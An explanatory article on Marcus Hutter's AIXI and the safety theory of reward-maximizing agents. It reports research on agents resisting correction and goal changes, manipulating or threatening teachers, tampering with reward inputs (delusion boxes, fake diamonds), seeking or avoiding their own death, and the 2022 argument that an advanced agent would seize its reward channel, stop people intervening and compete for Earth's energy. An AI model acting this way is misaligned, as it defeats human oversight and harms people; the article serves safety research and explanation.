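# Marcus Hutter on universal AI, AIXI and the safety of reward-maximizing agents

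## AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizing agent

Marcus Hutter, born in Munich in 1967, is a German computer scientist who works on the mathematical foundations of artificial intelligence. He is best known for AIXI, an idealized agent that he defined in 2000. AIXI chooses its actions to maximize its expected reward, taking into account every world that a computer program could simulate. Nobody can build it, since it would need unlimited computation, but its exact definition allows researchers to give exact answers about how it would behave. Hutter, his students and their critics have used AIXI and related agents to work out what a superintelligence (a system far more capable than humans across a very broad range of tasks) would do to its own goals, to its reward and to the people who provide that reward.

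*HomePage of Marcus Hutter* lists his degrees in physics from the Ludwig Maximilian University and in informatics from the Technical University, both in Munich. In 2000 he joined IDSIA, a Swiss institute for AI research. He later became a professor at the Australian National University, where he now holds an honorary post, and in 2019 he moved to DeepMind in London as a senior researcher. His doctoral students include Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, and Jan Leike, who later led work on AI alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic.

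### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the part of AI concerned with agents that choose actions to get as much reward as possible. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Rewards may be rare, as in the chess example in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), where the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after any possible history, and the horizon is the number of future steps over which the agent adds up reward.

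Most RL theory simplifies the agent's task by assuming, for instance, that the rules of the environment stay the same or that the agent can recover from any mistake. Hutter assumes only that some computer program could produce the environment's responses. If a computer can simulate every physical process, as most scientists believe, this assumption covers every environment that could physically exist. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, makes this point.

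### The universal prior

The agent does not know which program it is facing, so it needs starting probabilities for all of them. Hutter took these from the general theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Hutter's original AIXI paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes using coin flips to feed random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The machine runs the bits as its program, and the prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the output begins with it. A given program of *l* bits comes up with probability 2 to the power of minus *l*, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Simpler explanations therefore start with higher probabilities, as Ockham's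 razor recommends, but every explanation starts with a probability above zero.

AIXI then learns by eliminating the programs that would have produced a different history. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a proof, adapted from Hutter's, that limits AIXI's total prediction error. The error at each step is the expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the true environment (its Kolmogorov complexity), these errors add up to at most *K* times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69*K*, over the whole infinite future. For an environment with a 1,000-bit description, the limit is about 693. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero, so the predictions converge on the truth. This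 holds only for the actions the agent actually takes, and the lack of a guarantee for other actions causes many problems.

### One line of mathematics

AIXI joins this method of prediction to exhaustive planning. In cycle *k*, with a horizon that ends at cycle *m*, it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

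The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is the universal machine, *q* a candidate program for the environment and ℓ(*q*) its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions *a*, print exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*. Cycles 1 to *k*−1 have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that does not reproduce them. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each max represents the agent taking the best action given what it has seen by that point. The "arg max" at the front selects the action with the highest resulting value.

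To see how the formula works, suppose that only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter is four times as likely, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can take action A, which gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, or action B, which gives a reward of 0 under the 10-bit program and 1 under the 12-bit program.

With one step left, A is worth 0.5 and B only 0.2, so the agent takes A. With ten steps left, taking A throughout yields 5. The agent could instead try B once. With probability 0.2, B gives a reward, and the agent keeps taking B for a total of 10. With probability 0.8, B gives nothing, and the agent takes A for the other nine steps, for a total of 4.5. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, which is more than 5, so the agent tries B even though B is probably worthless. The two plans are equal at four steps, and trying B is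 better with any more than that.

Practical RL systems often get a bonus for novelty, but AIXI's formula doesn't include one. AIXI explores only where the information is likely to increase its reward, and it stops once it is sure enough of its environment, as Genewein and colleagues note.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Legg and Hutter turned the same machinery into a definition of intelligence. They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and distilled them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

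$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment from the set *E* of all computable environments, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and *V* is the policy's expected total reward in μ. The score averages the policy's performance over all environments, giving more weight to simple ones.

Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent achieves higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior. This follows from the definition of AIXI as the agent that maximizes that average. It doesn't mean that AIXI does best in every environment. A program written for chess may well beat it at chess, at least until AIXI has seen enough games.

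*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that this average draws almost the entire score from environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, though almost all environments need more. A defender can answer that Ockham's razor is meant to favor simple worlds. One could also restrict the sum to tasks that people care about, but Genewein and colleagues observe that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the optimality guarantees.

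### No computer can run it

The formula sums over all programs, and no general method can separate the programs that will eventually print the right output from those that will run forever. Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that settles on the right action, but no one could tell when it had settled.

Hutter proposed his first computable version of AIXI in the same year as AIXI itself. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes this version, now known as AIXI*tl*, which considers only policies with programs of at most *l* bits and at most *t* units of computing time per cycle. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* first searches through all proofs up to some length and admits only programs that provably never overestimate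 their reward. Then, in every cycle, it runs the admitted programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. It performs at least as well as any policy within the limits that has such a proof. It is impractical, however, because each cycle takes time of the order of *t* times 2 to the power *l*. For programs of 100 bits, the multiplier is about 10 to the power 30. Hutter would have preferred an agent that was the best of those with a given time limit and kept to that limit itself, but in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his later account, he concedes that there may be no such agent.

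Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, gave up the guarantee and built an agent that could actually be run. They replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over tree-shaped models that predict the next bit of input from the last few dozen bits, again with a preference for small trees, and they replaced exhaustive planning with a search that samples possible futures. The same agent learned nine games and puzzles without knowing the rules of any. In one of them, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the wrong door and gains 10 for opening the right one. Listening loses it 1 point and gives the correct answer 85% of the time, so a good player accepts a small loss to get information before choosing a door. The agent came close to optimal play on this and seven other small tasks, including noughts and crosses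 and a three-card form of poker, after 2,500 to five million cycles of experience.

The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has about 10^60 possible states, and nobody knows the best strategy. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts when a power pill had made them harmless.

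Veness and colleagues acknowledged that the program's short-memory models could not have coped with real images or sound. They also had to add exploration by hand, making the program choose nearly all its actions at random at the start of the learning phase. AIXI explores without such help because it plans to the end of its life. The program searched between 2 and 12 steps ahead, and an agent that plans over so few steps often sees no gain in finding things out. (In the example with A and B, an agent that looked three steps ahead would never try B.) In 2012 Hutter wrote that these results were "finally muting" the complaint that his subject was only a theory. Later progress in AI mostly came from elsewhere, as Genewein and colleagues say, though they interpret the training of large language models as a rough approximation to universal prediction.

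### The choice of machine matters

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and there are infinitely many. For pure prediction, the choice matters little. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee, and described their results as "entirely negative".

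Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy, such as "always do nothing". They then define an environment, which they call hell, that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior would predict while the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior puts weight 1/2 on this environment and ε/2 on the ordinary universal prior, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new prior is as universal as the old one.

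An agent with this prior follows the policy. While it does, both parts of its prior make identical predictions, so no observation can distinguish them, and the hell environment keeps its probability of 1/(1+ε). If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1+ε), and the agent keeps following the policy whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and the policy earns 0.5 out of a possible 1 per step. With ten steps left, following the policy is worth 5 and departing from it is worth at most about 0.9. In the example with A and B, a failed experiment lost the agent half a point. Here the agent expects an experiment to lose it all future reward, so it never runs one and never learns that this expectation is wrong.

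A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI must predict a sequence of bits and follows a dogma that gets only every third bit right, whereas random guessing would get about half right. The machine that defines such a prior need not be very unusual. By their bound, for ε = 0.01, a seven-bit translator is enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the rigged one. They also built an "indifference" prior, under which all actions are equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXI*tl* from acting.

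AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal Turing machine undoes most of what Hutter had proved about its optimality. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure when the measure uses an ordinary machine. If the measure instead uses a machine chosen to favor doing nothing, a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Hutter had also shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but so is every other policy. For any two different policies, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes the first policy's choice at the point where they first differ, and 0 forever if it makes the second's. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory", good only relative to a choice of machine.

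In reply, one could look for a natural machine that rules out the perverse cases, but Markus Müller tried this in 2010 and failed. The obvious alternative is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard one, but this leaves open which machine is the standard. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train the predictor on as much interesting experience as possible, so that the starting point matters less. That seems right for prediction, but less obviously so for an agent whose prior keeps it from collecting the experience.

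The other remedy is to force the agent to explore. Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's students, designed an exploring agent called BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero whichever machine defines its prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a newer agent that acts at random a small fraction of the time and ends up within any chosen margin of the best reward still available from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap can meet this standard by making the most of the trap. Leike and Hutter had already raised this worry about BayesExp, which has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very probably harmful or dangerous. Forced exploration therefore replaces the risk that the agent never learns with the risk that it does itself irreversible harm while learning. The bad priors are contrived,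 and nobody has proved whether a machine chosen in good faith could yield one.

### Outside the world it models

AIXI's only contact with the world is through the actions it sends and the observations and rewards it receives. It cannot consider that it might be part of the world, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made this the starting point of *Embedded Agency* (2019). They compare AIXI to Alexei, who plays a video game. Alexei sees the screen, holds the controller, can keep the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the world she is trying to influence, with no clear boundary between them, and is made of the same stuff as everything else. She is too small to hold a full model of the world, and she has to reason about herself. Any real AI is in Emmy's position. People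 can open it up and alter it, and its reward arrives through physical parts that it may be able to reach, which makes reward tampering possible.

In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behavior as well as the world's. It estimates the reward that would follow each possible action if it then behaved as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. This removes the need for AIXI's enormous planning tree. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) recounts that, under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. The original proof relied on some convenient assumptions, but Kim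 and Lee have since shown that Self-AIXI can get arbitrarily close to optimal without them.

They still need the agent's hypotheses to include the truth, a condition called the "grain of truth". This is hard to satisfy when the truth includes the agent itself, whose behavior depends on its hypotheses. The usual solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle themselves. It avoids contradiction by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

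Self-AIXI still treats its own policy as separate from the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, again including Hutter, removes this separation. Its agent forms beliefs about whole universes that contain the agent itself, so what it learns about itself can be evidence about the world. This changes how it acts in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Under classical game theory, two identical copies playing this game should both betray. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and so cooperates. A universal prior encourages this reasoning because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter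 description than one with two unrelated agents.

Genewein and colleagues consider the embedding problem addressed by this work. That is fair for self-reference, since an agent can now hold consistent beliefs about a world that contains itself and others like it. The new theory helps less with Emmy's other difficulty, that she is smaller than her world, because its agent begins with a prior over all computable universes and relies on an oracle that no one could build.

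## Agents that can change their own goals or rewards

In 2012 Hutter imagined putting AIXI into a humanoid robot, such as Honda's ASIMO, and releasing it into society. Its reward would combine its own well-being, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from teachers. He guessed that it would probably improve itself, since that helps it collect reward, and that it would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more. He thought it would probably not hack its own reward system, which he called taking drugs, because an early death would leave it with little reward in the long run. He left open whether a pure reward maximizer would be friendly or a psychopath.

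### The delusion box

Hutter attached a warning to his guess about drugs by citing a paper that suggested the opposite. In that paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. In each cycle the agent sends the box a program, which the box uses to alter whatever the world returns. A reward maximizer can have the box replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

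The agent may use the box without being certain that it works. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box working, and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two-thirds when *r* is 0.5.

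Unlike a human addict, this agent can still reason and observe the world, because the box changes only its reward. Ring and Orseau then allowed the world to overwrite the agent's code, so that the agent could die. In the simple case they analyzed, the agent receives the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive. Hutter had expected the risk of death to keep the robot off drugs, but in this case it gives the drugged agent a reason to defend itself.

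Agents that seek to reach a goal or to predict their observations also use the box, although doing so blinds them to their real environment. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not, because it learns nothing from observations that it has programmed. Ring and Orseau presented most of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Hutter and his colleagues at the Australian National University later proved theorems, first about agents that can rewrite their own goals.

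### Three ways to judge a rewritten goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) gave their agent a utility function that scores each history between 0 and 1. An ordinary RL agent is the special case in which the score is the latest reward. Each action combines a move in the world with a choice of utility function for the next step. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug. Typing a certain command will make its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board.

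Whether the agent types the command depends on how it calculates the value of a plan. Everitt and colleagues compared three value functions:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)$$

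Here *t* is the current step, *h* with index *k* is the history up to step *k*, *u* with an index is the agent's utility function at that step, and γ is a discount factor that gives later utility less weight. The expectation marked "old" is calculated as if the agent's current policy keeps choosing its actions, while the one marked "new" accounts for the different choices a rewritten agent will make.

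Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent plays well enough to earn 0.5 per step. It can type the command along with its next move, but a rewritten agent has no reason to play well and earns nothing from then on by the original standard. The three agents value their options as follows.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects moves from | Keep the goal | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | its present policy | 5 | 10 |
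| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its future policy | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that always does this, and they warned that the agent might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses to change its goal, and any policy it does switch to will still choose the best actions by its original utility function.

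Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would protect their goals. The theorem gives the conditions under which they would: the agent must foresee the effects of a modification and judge them by its current goal. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains from the change. The 2016 result holds regardless of how the agent breaks ties.

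It assumes that the agent knows which actions modify it and how, and that neither its utility nor its predictions about the world depend on the modification itself. It also covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess player could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, much as Ring and Orseau's agent uses its box. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent for that problem that treats reward as evidence about a utility function it has to learn. A constraint on the agent's actions removes its incentive to corrupt the evidence.

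### When the reward is wrong

An agent that treats reward as evidence still has to tell good evidence from bad. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied how hard this is in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They distinguished a state's true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from its observed reward, the number the agent receives. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, converts the true reward into the observed one. Corruption includes accidental errors as well as hacking. In one real case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, losing every race but scoring about 20% more than a winning strategy would have. In a hypothetical case, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

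If nothing limits how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Every world has a mirror world in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, but a different corruption function makes the observed rewards the same. The robot can't tell whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round. An agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two always add up to 1 per step. Everitt and colleagues measured performance by regret, the shortfall from an agent that knows which world it is in. They proved that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

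They then made the problem much easier by assuming that the agent knows a limit on the number of corrupt states, that it can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high true reward are common. Even so, Bayesian learning can fail almost completely. If 100 states might be corrupt but only two are, an agent can lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 per step.

An agent that maximizes observed reward fails because it heads for a corrupt state with a high observed reward. An agent that maximizes expected true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence, can do just as badly. After visiting every state, it settles on the one it expects to have the highest true reward. But the same observations are consistent with a world in which that state is nearly worthless and the best state looks like the worst. Further visits don't help, because a corrupt state returns the same false reward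 each time.

Everitt and colleagues offered two remedies. The first is to let the agent learn a state's reward while in other states. In ordinary RL, an agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so it can't check an inflated value against another source. Suppose that at most *q* states give corrupt information, and that the agent can learn about every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. A majority vote then recovers the true rewards, and the average regret of the agent that maximizes expected true reward falls to zero. With one corrupt state, three different states are enough. The house robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. Stories about human life and careful laboratory evaluations could also provide such feedback. Watching what people do is less reliable, because their actions mainly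 reveal the value of states they can soon reach.

The second remedy, quantilization, needs no extra information. Jessica Taylor had proposed it in 2016 as a way to make agents optimize less hard. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, and stays there. If there are many good states and few corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. With *N* states in all, the best threshold is 1 minus the square root of *q*/*N*, and the average regret per step is then at most

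$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

To illustrate the idea, Everitt and colleagues ran several agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, observed an average reward of 0.924 but earned an average true reward of 0.009. A quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 observed 0.915 and earned a true reward of 0.765.

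But with a single goal tile, the same quantilizer earned a true reward of only 0.049. Choosing evenly between the two tiles above its threshold would have earned 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised its true reward to 0.378. Results varied a lot between runs, since an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there. The grid doesn't meet the conditions of the guarantee, which requires good states to be common, and real tasks may not meet them either. Everitt and colleagues thought the boat race might meet them, because there are many ways to win and a quantilizer would lose only about 20% of the score.

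### Tampering with the source of the reward

In the 2017 model, the agent could enter a corrupt state but could not create one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues dropped this restriction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and asked when an agent has a reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward.

They answered with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Suppose the agent's first action can change its reward function before the second step. The diagram then contains the path

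first action → reward function at step 2 → reward at step 2

and tampering may pay. If the designers can remove every such path, it can't. The method is better at ruling motives out than at establishing them, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

Everitt and colleagues distinguished two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, which is the rule that turns states into reward, or it can feed that function false information. A self-driving car does the second if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

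Their example of the first kind is a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds by mistake. The user corrects this if the agent walks past them. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An ordinary RL agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

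The remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed for self-rewriting programs, is to judge future plans by the current reward function. An ordinary agent at step *k* maximizes the first of these sums, and the modified agent maximizes the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

*S* is the state of the world and Θ is the setting of the reward function. The second sum keeps Θ fixed at its current value, so the agent gains nothing by changing the reward function to give higher rewards later.

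The agent may still have an incentive to control what it does later. If it expects its future self to follow whatever reward function is in place at that time, it has a reason to keep the current one. In the grid example, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. This is the realistic agent described in 2016, which protects a mistaken goal as strongly as a good one.

Everitt and colleagues' alternative is an agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions, even though this may be false. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid correction. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. It plans essentially as the ignorant agent does. That agent's indifference looked like a defect in 2016 because it could lead the agent to damage itself by accident, but here the same indifference lets people correct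 the agent. Designers have to decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than being able to change it.

A third design tries to learn the reward function that the user intends, so it has a reason to visit the user as soon as possible. But its incentive to get information may be so strong that it interrogates the user by force. It may also ignore a valid correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how people express their wishes.

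These results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, other people can read the reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate. The reward function must also score states of the world rather than its own later settings. For the agent that anticipates its future goals, changes to the reward function must reveal nothing else useful about the world.

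Judging plans by the current reward function does not stop an agent from falsifying its inputs. In a second grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. An ordinary RL agent covers its view with fakes and walks to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy, which goes back to *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that adds a fake diamond to its view still believes that no diamond is there, so the fake earns no reward. A reward function could also examine the agent's whole history of actions and observations, but designers who could specify exactly which histories deserve reward might as well write the policy themselves.

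To use beliefs in this way, designers would need a reward function that interprets them correctly, and beliefs that keep track of the task. Both are hard to guarantee if the way the agent encodes its beliefs changes as it learns. One version of its world model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and the next as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behavior. An agent that anticipates this may resist updates to its world model, just as the realistic agent resists updates to its goal.

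Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent maximizes what its designers specify, setting aside the possibility that training produces a system with a different objective. They left open how to write a good reward function. They called turning their principles into practical, scalable algorithms "an important next step". They did not expect the alternative, isolating or encrypting the reward process, to keep working as agents became more capable.

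### Death and the range of rewards

Hutter's 2012 list also included suicide. He guessed that whether a robot would kill itself depends on its upbringing, and that one that had learned to expect maximal reward forever after death probably would, while one that expected minimal reward would not. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that the numbers used for reward can determine whether an agent would kill itself, even without such beliefs.

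The result arises because some of the programs in AIXI's universal prior stop producing output at some point, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that receives no further observations takes no further actions. They proved that, for a reward maximizer, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

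An agent that has ten steps left and expects a reward of 0.5 per step values living at 5 and dying at 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of living to −5 but leaves the value of dying at 0. In ordinary RL, this subtraction would not affect the agent's choices, because every option would lose the same amount. Here, death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative.

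They tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. This would avoid having to define a forbidden action, which the agent might find a way around. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own right and would need a relatively safe way to end itself.

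A further difficulty is that AIXI has to learn about its environment and can learn only while it survives. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 10% risk of death per step and another gives none but otherwise makes the same predictions. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so after 50 steps they are about 200 times lower. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually follows shrinks to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

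Hutter has since questioned the interpretation behind these results. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It could equally represent ignorance, because some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They examine a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst about whatever those hypotheses leave open, though they note that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst case is 0 forever, and the agent values its options as before. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst case is −1 forever, so the agent avoids the missing probability instead of seeking it. The preference for survival therefore holds under both interpretations, but the preference for shutdown depends on reading the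 missing probability as death.

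## The 2022 argument that advanced agents will seize their reward

Ring and Orseau gave their agent a delusion box and asked whether the agent would use it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) asked whether an advanced agent would make one for itself. Michael Cohen was then a doctoral student at Oxford, working with Michael Osborne. They and Hutter concluded that it probably would, and that the consequences would be catastrophic. The problem starts when an agent has to infer its goal from its rewards, because it can't tell from the rewards alone what they stand for.

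### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

Suppose a magic box accurately measures how good the world is and displays the result as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is always right, so the usual worry that designers will reward the wrong thing doesn't arise. Nobody could write the agent a model of the world, so it must learn how its actions affect its reward.

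Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. Its reward could be the number on the box (the box hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the camera hypothesis). An agent that believes the box hypothesis will try to improve the world, while one that believes the camera hypothesis will try to control the camera's view.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, because reward reaches it only through the camera. The experiment can therefore refute only the box hypothesis.

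An invented example shows why the agent would bother. Suppose it considers the hypotheses equally likely, honest work earns 0.6 a round, and 1,000 rounds remain. Honest work is then worth 600. If the agent covers the camera with a paper showing 1 and the camera hypothesis is true, it can leave the paper there and collect 1,000. If the box hypothesis is true, it loses one round and goes back to work for 599.4. The test is worth

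$$0.5\times 1000+0.5\times 599.4=799.7$$

on average, well above 600. The agent would run the test even if it thought the camera hypothesis unlikely. With *n* rounds left, the test pays whenever the probability *p* of the camera hypothesis satisfies

$$p>\frac{0.6}{0.4n+0.6}$$

For 1,000 rounds, the threshold is about 0.15%.

### From the test to a competition for energy

In practice, people would take the paper away and switch the agent off. Cohen agrees in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that crude tampering would be a poor way to get reward over the long term. A capable agent would first make sure that nobody could stop it. Cohen therefore doubts that the argument holds for agents too weak to take over the world. This makes the argument hard to test in advance, since a weaker agent with the same motive would have good reason to behave.

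Once in control, the agent would still want to make its reward safer, Cohen and Hutter argue in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damages the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. People would lose that competition and be left without the energy they need to grow food.

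The argument rests on six numbered assumptions, which Cohen restates and defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| Assumption | Step it supports |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human. | It thinks of both the box and the camera hypothesis. |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and probably acts rationally on them. | It looks for a test when the answer is worth having. |
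| 3. It probably has no large initial bias against the camera hypothesis. | It takes both hypotheses seriously. |
| 4. A test that separates them is possible and costs little under either hypothesis. | It runs the test, and the box hypothesis fails. |
| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it. | It can find a way to take control of its reward. |
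| 6. It can probably beat a weaker agent in any game that can be won. | It defeats people who try to stop it or who need the same energy. |

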